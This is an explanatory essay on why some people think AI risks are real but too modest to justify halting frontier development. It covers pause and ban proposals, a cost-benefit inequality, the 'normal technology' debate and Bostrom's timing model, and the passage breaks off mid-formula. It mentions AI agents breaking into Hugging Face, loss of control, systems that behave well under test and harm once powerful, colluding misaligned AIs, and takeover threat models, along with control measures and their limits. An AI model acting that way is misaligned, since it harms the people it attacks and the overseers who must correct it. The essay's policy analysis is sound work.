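# Why some people think AI's risks are real but too modest to justify halting frontier development

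## The view and the halt it rejects

The moderate-risk view of artificial intelligence (AI) is that its risks are real but too modest to justify halting frontier development, the training of AI systems more capable than any that exist. Companies doing this work include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. People who hold the view accept that such systems could do great harm. Someone might use one to build a biological weapon or attack computer networks. A system might also act against the intentions of the people responsible for it, who could then neither stop nor correct it, which researchers call loss of control. Either could end in catastrophe, meaning millions of deaths or worse, and some researchers fear human extinction. People who hold the moderate-risk view still think the companies should continue, usually with more care than they take now.

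*Are AI existential risks real*, a July 2025 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, is a clear example of this view. It grants that nobody has solved alignment (making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend) and that building generally intelligent systems before somebody does would be extremely risky. But it argues that such systems seem remote, which leaves plenty of time to work on the problem, and that policymakers would do better to spend most of their energy on more urgent harms.

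It has become much harder to argue that automated AI research is far off. In 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. A year later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), an open letter which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The companies may be wrong about how close they are.

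Other versions of the view do without it. Dean Ball, Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI, expects AI to change society deeply and thinks that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well", as the blogger thezvi reported in *The Pacing of the Frontier* in August 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks people can make the risks very small, provided they make the right choices.

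### Neighbouring positions

This view is easy to confuse with two others whose holders also oppose a halt. Some people see no serious risk, and Ball describes them as believing that AI is nothing new and that no transformation will occur. Others think the danger is grave but that a halt is impossible or likely to make matters worse.

Two imaginary cases show how the moderate-risk view differs from denying the danger and from thinking it grave. First, suppose a halt had no drawbacks, such as delayed medicines, lost revenue or an advantage for a rival country. Somebody with the moderate-risk view would accept it, since even a small danger is worth removing if nothing is lost, while somebody who denies the danger would see no point. Now suppose that governments could enforce a halt reliably, but it had large drawbacks. Somebody who thinks the danger modest would reject it, though somebody who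 thinks the danger grave would probably still want it.

Some doubts about a pause don't depend on thinking the risks are modest. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that a pause is "literally impossible". He was talking about what companies will agree to, and his remark doesn't show how large he thinks the danger is. In July 2026 thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, wrote that he hopes humanity will "manage to not die", so he doesn't consider the risk modest. But he added that until OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face that month, he would have opposed forcing a pause on the companies, because the tools for it were poor and it was too early.

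Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He shares the claim that a halt is infeasible with Giansiracusa, and his points about benefits and safety with the moderate-risk view. These arguments need separate answers, because proof that governments could verify a halt would not persuade someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary.

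### What a halt would stop

A halt means stopping frontier development, which is narrower than "stopping AI". The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, sketched the simplest design in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Companies would have to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers. They could keep earning money from existing chatbots and coding tools, but they could not train successors. The rule would not stop all progress. Companies might stockpile training data for later, and human engineers would still find more efficient ways to run old models.

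Such a stop would also cover models that a company keeps for its own use. Otherwise, a company could release nothing and still advance quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems.

Halts differ in what ends them. A pause runs for a fixed time, while a moratorium lasts until stated conditions are met. A ban forbids a kind of system outright, sometimes permanently and sometimes with conditions for lifting it. Campaigners and legislators use these words loosely. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would "pause" advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has established clear rules and a way to review models. This is a moratorium because it has conditions for ending but no end date.

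*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed a call for a "prohibition" on superintelligence and then denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. That describes the aim fairly, but no developer can currently meet the demand, so it would stop the work about as surely as a ban.

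The ban's scope matters as much as its length. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Hardin defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar set a lower threshold, matching human performance across a broad range of tasks, and they include any system that somebody could easily modify to do so. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, wrote in a comment on Pacing the Frontier that frontier companies are very close to AI that can exceed even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. If he is right, a ban under either definition would be nearly equivalent to a halt to frontier development.

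Many people who hold the moderate-risk view prefer pacing, which means slowing frontier development or tying each step to safety checks, without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, insists that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Ball says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. The distinction between pacing and halting is not always clear, since the AI Futures Project treats a temporary pause as the first and easiest way to pace. A six-month stop within a ten-year programme of safety checks could be seen as either.

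### Calls to stop or slow, 2023 to 2026

The public argument began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*; Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not. The letter also drew opposition from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who work on AI and ethics and objected that it focused on hypothetical threats instead of present misuse.

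Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He compares studying them to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026, he thought models offered enough faults and clues to study that a year or two of delay could greatly reduce the risk.

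On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement on superintelligence. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including eight from Nobel laureates. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, unlike the 2023 letter, which called for a temporary pause. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, though a poll run by a campaign deserves some caution.

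The *Pacing the Frontier* letter followed on 28 July 2026, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The employees who signed it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to a count reproduced by thezvi, about 4% of the workforce at those two companies and Google signed, including many senior scientists.

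MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, with Casar as a sponsor. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), says the two men unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development indefinitely. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

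Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had decided that AI was advancing much faster because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and that the break-in at Hugging Face was a warning to every company. Altman publicly agreed the same day.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined legislation, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successors (Common Dreams, 2026). Casar replied that the country must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Anthropic meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which Häggström (2026) harshly criticized in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei proposed slowing to 50 km/h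 when the only sane thing was to stop the car. After the second essay, he revised Amodei's proposed speed in the analogy from 50 to 85 km/h.

### When a halt is worth its price

Stopping the car is obviously right if the edge is near and the stop costs a few minutes. People who reject a halt think that the edge is probably far away, or that the stop would cost a great deal, or that the driver can learn to see through fog while moving. An inequality keeps these disagreements apart. A halt is worth its price if

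(p₀ − p₁) × L > B + C

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe without the halt, and p₁ is the chance with it. L is the loss from a catastrophe, B is the value of the benefits the halt postpones, and C is the harm the halt causes.

If a halt delays a medicine by five years, B includes only those five years of its use, because the medicine still arrives. If a halt lets a less careful developer take the lead, any extra danger of catastrophe belongs in p₁, which could then be higher than p₀. C includes everything else, such as lost jobs and the burdens of enforcement.

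If the baseline risk is 5% and a halt removes a fifth of it, the chance of catastrophe falls by one percentage point, to 4%. The halt is then justified only if the loss from a catastrophe is more than a hundred times as large as the benefits the halt postpones and the harm it causes, combined. People who argue for a halt by citing the 5% leave out the most important step, which is estimating how much of that risk the halt would remove.

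Cutting the chance of catastrophe by even one percentage point can save many lives. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, the cut saves 100,000 lives on average. If it would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the same cut saves 80 million on average, not counting the future generations who would never be born.

People with very different estimates of the risk can agree on how much a halt would reduce it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a halt would eliminate it expects a reduction of one percentage point. So does someone who puts the risk at 40% and thinks a halt would remove only a fortieth of it. The AI Futures Project gives an illustration with a much larger reduction, in which a system of enforced risk limits cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. A reduction of about 35 points would make such a system worth having even if a takeover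 would do only about three times as much harm as the system itself.

People who call the risk "too modest to justify a halt" can therefore mean different things and may share no premises. They may think the chance of catastrophe is low to begin with, or that it is high but a halt would barely change it. They may think the loss would be bounded, because humanity would recover or because people who never come into existence lose nothing. Or they may think the risk is sizeable by anyone's standard but modest compared with the benefits of continued development or the harm of a halt, either of which could be very large.

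The answer also depends on what the halt is compared with. Suppose that pacing alone would bring the 5% down to 4.2%. A halt that reaches 4% then lowers the risk by only another 0.2 percentage points, so to justify the halt, the loss must be more than 500 times the extra harm from stopping rather than slowing. Much of Amodei's case rests on this kind of comparison. If Häggström is right that the pacing on offer does almost nothing, the halt is again responsible for the full percentage point of reduction.

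Not everyone accepts this calculation. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whom thezvi quotes, says that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%, and that if they disagreed this way about a bridge collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately. They would not first add up what commuters stood to lose. His argument is about what risk anyone may impose on others, so showing that p₀ − p₁ is small does not rebut it.

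People who weigh a halt's benefits against its harms and conclude that it isn't justified mostly give one or more of four reasons. First, they say AI is an ordinary technology, dangerous in ways that societies have learned to live with before. Second, they say its benefits outweigh the danger, so each year of delay does more harm than it prevents. Third, they say developers can find and fix its faults along the way, while the damage is still small. Fourth, they say a halt wouldn't help, because others would carry on or because the danger would be much the same when the halt ended.

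## AI as a dangerous but ordinary technology

The best-known case for treating AI as an ordinary technology is *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a normal technology because they expect it to change society over decades, as those did, and think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. The word doesn't imply that AI is minor or safe, and five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either. They are expanding the argument into a book for 2027.

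Both men accept that terrorists and criminals will use AI, and they expect its capabilities to keep growing indefinitely. They and supporters of a halt disagree about where the danger arises and what would contain it.

### Why the effects should take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds. Researchers invent new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Companies turn the methods into applications. People then adopt the applications and slowly rearrange their work around them. In a set of slides that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The language model is the method, and a code editor that uses it is the application. Adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make their own simple apps.

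Concern for safety slows the later stages. In earlier research, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because it is hard to foresee how a more complicated model will fail. The hospital software company Epic had a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the condition.

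Organizations also change slowly. Electricity made little visible difference to productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factories did not benefit much until their owners redesigned the whole layout around production lines. And people may use AI less than headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

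Some skills need practice in the real world, where mistakes hurt people. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades. Skorburg (2026) reports in *Will AI Harm Us?* that by June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. He thinks the unreliability of today's AI agents protects people from an AI takeover for now, though he doesn't expect that protection to last.

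Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and dangers of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, rather than when companies develop it. If so, a halt to frontier development would stop the wrong stage. Regulators would usually have years to act after a dangerous system was invented and before it spread through hospitals, courts or power stations.

The economic half of this prediction has held up well so far. In May, the journalist Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, economic growth was average and unemployment was under 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable to automation. In November, Mint's opinion column *Data-centre slowdown* contrasted the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI had released with the columnist's own bank, which still had no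 chatbot that could sort out a funds transfer. But slow adoption by businesses offers little protection if the danger comes from a single attacker or from inside the company that built the system.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the important quantity is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People who fear superintelligence often focus instead on intelligence, which they picture as a scale with other animals below humans and future AI far above. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think an AI system should be compared with people who also have AI, and they doubt that the system would be far more powerful.

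Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable system threatens human control only if it acquires power, so they focus on preventing that. Researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could prevent it, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that operators give each system access only to the files and tools its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it while it runs, and fit automatic cut-offs like those that suspend trading when a market crashes. They don't want a human to approve every action, because the reviewer would start approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor would win the business.

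These controls are much easier to maintain if the system can't outwit or persuade its overseers. The two men therefore make a testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and they think skilled humans are already close to that limit.

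### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think preventing accidents is mainly the job of the companies that develop and deploy AI. They argue that customers often punish carelessness, and that regulators should step in where customers don't. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. This is encouraging, but it is easy to see a car crash and know whom to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and regulators were slow to act.

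They also see arms races as an old problem. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators cut corners to compete until regulation made them pay for poor safety. They expect less of a race between countries, because an accident mostly hurts the country that allowed it. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never produced an arms race, and leave military AI out of the analysis.

Misuse is harder to stop inside the model than at the point of attack. If a criminal requests a persuasive email to an employee, the model cannot distinguish marketing from the start of a theft, because it has no access to the criminal's plan. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest people who want help with similar emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend relying mainly on email filters, secure browsers and staff training. They add that defenders can use the same models to find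 and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger, meaning that the true risk could be zero and research could show it. They think it may resemble the case of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation probably wouldn't settle the odds.

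In a famous thought experiment, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system that much power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. They take more seriously the possibility that a system behaves well in tests and does harm once it has power. But they regard this as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. The 2026 incidents involving autonomous agents are a test of whether they are right.

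*AI as Normal Technology* argues that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power deserve more attention than catastrophic risks. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental doom, who claim no special expertise in AI, make the related argument that new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies than alarmed people suppose.

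### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to put numbers on a halt's benefits and drawbacks. They say nobody has a record of similar events, or a precise model, from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. They argue that governments should instead prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is right. They therefore favour resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and oppose nonproliferation, which limits the spread of a dangerous capability by restricting who may build or obtain it.

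Many of their proposals, such as early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, would make sense even if superintelligence were near, but others might not. For example, they want to encourage competition, including through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

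Thompson admired the essay but asked what would follow if it were wrong. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He fears that AI will acquire dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, and he can understand a government stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. In their 2026 reply, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. They answer that their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares, and that it never relied on slow adoption. This is a fair answer, but it means the history of electric factories and hospital software is no reason to worry less about misuse.

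The reply also gives three marks of an extraordinary government measure. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people anticipate but nobody has yet demonstrated. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, as when a government restricts a company because criminals might misuse its product. It bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration or executive order. A measure may have only one or two of these marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

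A halt to frontier development is plainly precautionary. Whether it burdens the wrong people depends on the danger. A halt meant to prevent bioterrorism would restrict companies because of what terrorists might do, but if the worry is loss of control, the company training the system is creating the danger itself. Whether a halt bypasses the normal political process depends on how it comes about. Sanders and Casar want a drastic law, but they are asking Congress to pass it in the usual way.

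Narayanan and Kapoor cite nuclear nonproliferation as an example of how demanding such measures can become. It has required international inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such bottleneck for AI, since the core techniques are widely known and well-funded rivals can match the best models within months. They consider chip export controls a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. To prevent that spread, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones, then tighten the rules as the technology improved. Narayanan and Kapoor ask people who want extraordinary measures to say where they would stop.

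They also think governments have overreacted before. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, sought a guaranteed way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The government was wrong, but the comparison favours AI because encryption mostly protects people, whereas an AI system that can find a way into a hospital's network is at least as useful to attackers as to defenders.

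Automated vulnerability detection is a closer parallel. For years, programs called fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems and used the tools to find and fix flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers briefly had the advantage when computer worms and viruses first spread across the internet, and that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They grant that government help with security might have reduced the damage. A fuzzer also does only part of an attacker's work, since somebody with skill must still turn the flaw into a break-in, whereas the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face did all of it.

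Resilience against cyber attacks would mean using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, which currently lack the staff to do it. It would also mean paying security experts to find and report flaws well beyond technology companies' products. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can improve the screening of synthetic biology orders and track access to dangerous materials. Trusted experts could also try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the defences before an attacker does. These measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI.

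Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have done too little to build resilience. It requires Congress to provide funding and many agencies to work together, which the US federal government does badly. The federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing requirements, which both camps support. Restricting a few companies is easier and more satisfying than building resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if governments don't invest in resilience, events will force them into more burdensome and less effective measures.

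This admission weakens their case more than they acknowledge. Resilience may well be better than a halt, but a government has to provide it first. If the government won't, the choice is between a halt and a society with poor defences. The same government would also have to enforce the halt, but stopping a few companies requires much less cooperation than securing every hospital.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

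The most detailed answer to the original essay is *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which the AI Futures Project published in the summer of 2025. It predicts that AI will enter a cycle of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and become capable enough to make most of Narayanan and Kapoor's limits irrelevant. It also responds to the essay's arguments on their own terms.

The AI Futures Project argues that the speed of adoption depends more on the boldest users than on cautious institutions. Hospitals may have resisted complicated sepsis predictors, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures count anyone who uses AI, however little, so they don't refute the finding that it took up few working hours. The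 AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, because a government aide could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

Their more damaging point is that the users who most need to adopt AI in their scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are expert users with little regulation to slow them down, and recursive self-improvement needs no outside customers. If AI systems speed up research inside a company, development is a form of deployment, and Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for worrying less about development no longer holds. Excluding military AI also leaves out much of what drives competition between countries. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

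The AI Futures Project doubts that the speed limits are fixed, either. Self-driving cars took decades because their software learned inefficiently from experience. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, and future systems may learn more efficiently too. Both sides expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, but the AI Futures Project adds that a gradual increase can still be dangerously fast.

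They agree that intelligence is hard to define when comparing two people who are close, such as Mozart and Einstein. But Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone trying to predict what each would do ought to know that. They also see no reason to think today's best human forecasters have reached the limit, because forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s. They concede that forecasting may be closer to its ceiling than most skills.

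Some critics approve of Narayanan and Kapoor's controls for systems near human level but expect them to fail against anything much more capable. A good password protects you from an ordinary criminal, but not from a foreign intelligence service determined to get in. Even spy agencies, which take computer security seriously, still worry about their own staff's loyalty. They also argue that giving defenders better AI doesn't solve this, because if the attackers' and defenders' systems are both misaligned, they may cooperate against everyone else.

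The sharpest disagreement is over speculative risk. The AI Futures Project observes that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to worry about AI eroding social trust, yet nobody has a precise model of how that might happen either. In early March 2020, some commentators thought predictions of a pandemic relied on too many unproven assumptions, though the virus was already spreading fast. Being unsure whether something is safe is no reason to act as if it were. Narayanan and Kapoor do want research into misalignment and readiness to change course, but research can settle the question only if it produces an answer before anyone builds a dangerous system.

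The AI Futures Project says that long timelines don't justify waiting, because even if the crisis is 25 or 50 years away, people will wish they had prepared sooner, as they now do with climate change and antibiotic resistance. The AI Futures Project still considers Narayanan and Kapoor about 75% allies. Both sides want transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the AI Futures Project doesn't want to ban open-weight models while leaving the big companies alone.

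The two sides have since moved apart on policy. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project says he wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. But the two sides now agree more on what would settle the argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, though he denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

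That is a large exception if the leading companies are right that they could be close to automating AI research. It is also hard to apply, because if automation increases gradually, as he and Kapoor predicted, there may be no clear point at which AI stops being normal.

### How many months defenders have

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation relies heavily on how quickly open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones. In their 2026 essay, they put the lag at a few months at most. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated 4.4 months in September, and the research institute Epoch AI estimated four, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but Epoch's similar figure supports its estimate. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the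 Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Few people can run the largest open models themselves. One version of Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialized chips. The best open model that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, so a lone attacker with modest hardware is well over four months behind the frontier. Governments and well-funded criminal groups can run the larger models, so they don't face this extra lag.

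The gap can also grow. Mozilla found that the length of task open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models, and at those rates open models would catch up in about a year. But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the Chinese lag might reach nine months. The US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American companies had got better at stopping rivals from training models on their outputs. Nine months is only an estimate, and Raschka's later figure for Kimi is much lower. But if the estimate is roughly right, chips are more of a bottleneck than the comparison with uranium suggests, and restrictions can cause some delay.

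A delay of three to nine months is still too little to justify a permanent system of licences and inspections, as Narayanan and Kapoor rightly say. But defenders have only those same months to prepare. Suppose a company trains a model that can break into hospital networks, and at first gives it only to people who protect them. If open models are six months behind on hacking, hospitals have about six months before anyone with enough hardware can run something similar without safeguards. A software company might write a fix within weeks, but thousands of hospitals must then install it, and the normal-technology argument itself relies on institutions like hospitals being slow to change. Attackers don't have to wait for them. A shorter lag therefore makes nonproliferation less useful without making resilience any easier.

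Some defences would take much longer to replace. Andrew Bailey, the head of the Bank of England, warned in November that encryption might be at risk, according to the Mint opinion column *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*. If he is right, banks and governments could hardly replace it everywhere in six months.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restrictions can also hurt defenders, and an attack on Hugging Face supports this. Its staff asked closed frontier models for help and the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so they used the open-weight model GLM instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. But companies could check who the defenders are and give them a version that will help, so the case doesn't show that everyone needs the most capable models.

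Nonproliferation limits who has an existing capability, while a halt stops the developers it covers from creating the next one. The short lag is a good argument against a halt that covers only American companies, because others could catch up in roughly a few months. It has little force against a halt that every developer observes, because hospitals could keep repairing their systems while attackers' models improved only slowly.

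## The benefits a halt would postpone

A halt might give hospitals time to repair their computers, but it might also delay new treatments for their patients. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If more capable AI would save many of them, a halt would have to prevent more deaths than it caused to be justified.

People can argue this way without thinking the danger is modest. Some would accept a very high chance of disaster because they think the postponed benefits (B in the inequality above) are enormous.

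### Risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He was an early and influential writer on the danger that AI could destroy humanity, and he still takes it seriously. But he thinks heart surgery is a better analogy for building superintelligence than the common one, Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette is unharmed, while a patient who refuses surgery still dies. A patient with advanced coronary disease might live several more months without an operation, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years.

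Bostrom makes the same point against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. He replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

The comparison with surgery is incomplete because human extinction, unlike a patient's death, would also prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom sets that loss aside by adopting the person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people who exist and gives no weight to creating additional people. He leaves the interests of possible future people for later work, along with questions such as whether AI systems deserve moral concern.

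### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, new medicine holds everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

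(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

If superintelligence adds only 20 years, people would live 60 more years instead of 1,400, and the limit drops to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If each year after the launch were also worth twice as much as a year now, the limit would rise to about 67%.

These limits concern average life expectancy, and people can reasonably refuse a gamble that improves their average. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He also notes that x could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so in the simple model a 97% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 97% of people. Hardly anyone would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, even though this would leave survivors and extinction would not.

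The limit is so high because 1,400 is such a large number. Suppose a safe superintelligence had only a 1% chance of delivering those years, and people otherwise lived their usual 40. The average after a successful launch would then be 53.6 years, and launching would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 25%.

The limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people instead value each year 3% less than the one before, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. The limit then falls from 97% to 44%, which is still a high risk to accept.

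### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, people can delay launching superintelligence while safety research reduces the danger by a fixed fraction each year. During the delay, 2.5% of them die annually, a constant rate that corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life. After a successful launch, the rate drops immediately to 0.07%.

A further year of waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe, but some people die during that year and miss a launch that would have saved them. Let m₀ be the death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after it, and r the rate at which research reduces the danger. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best launch date shows that people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to

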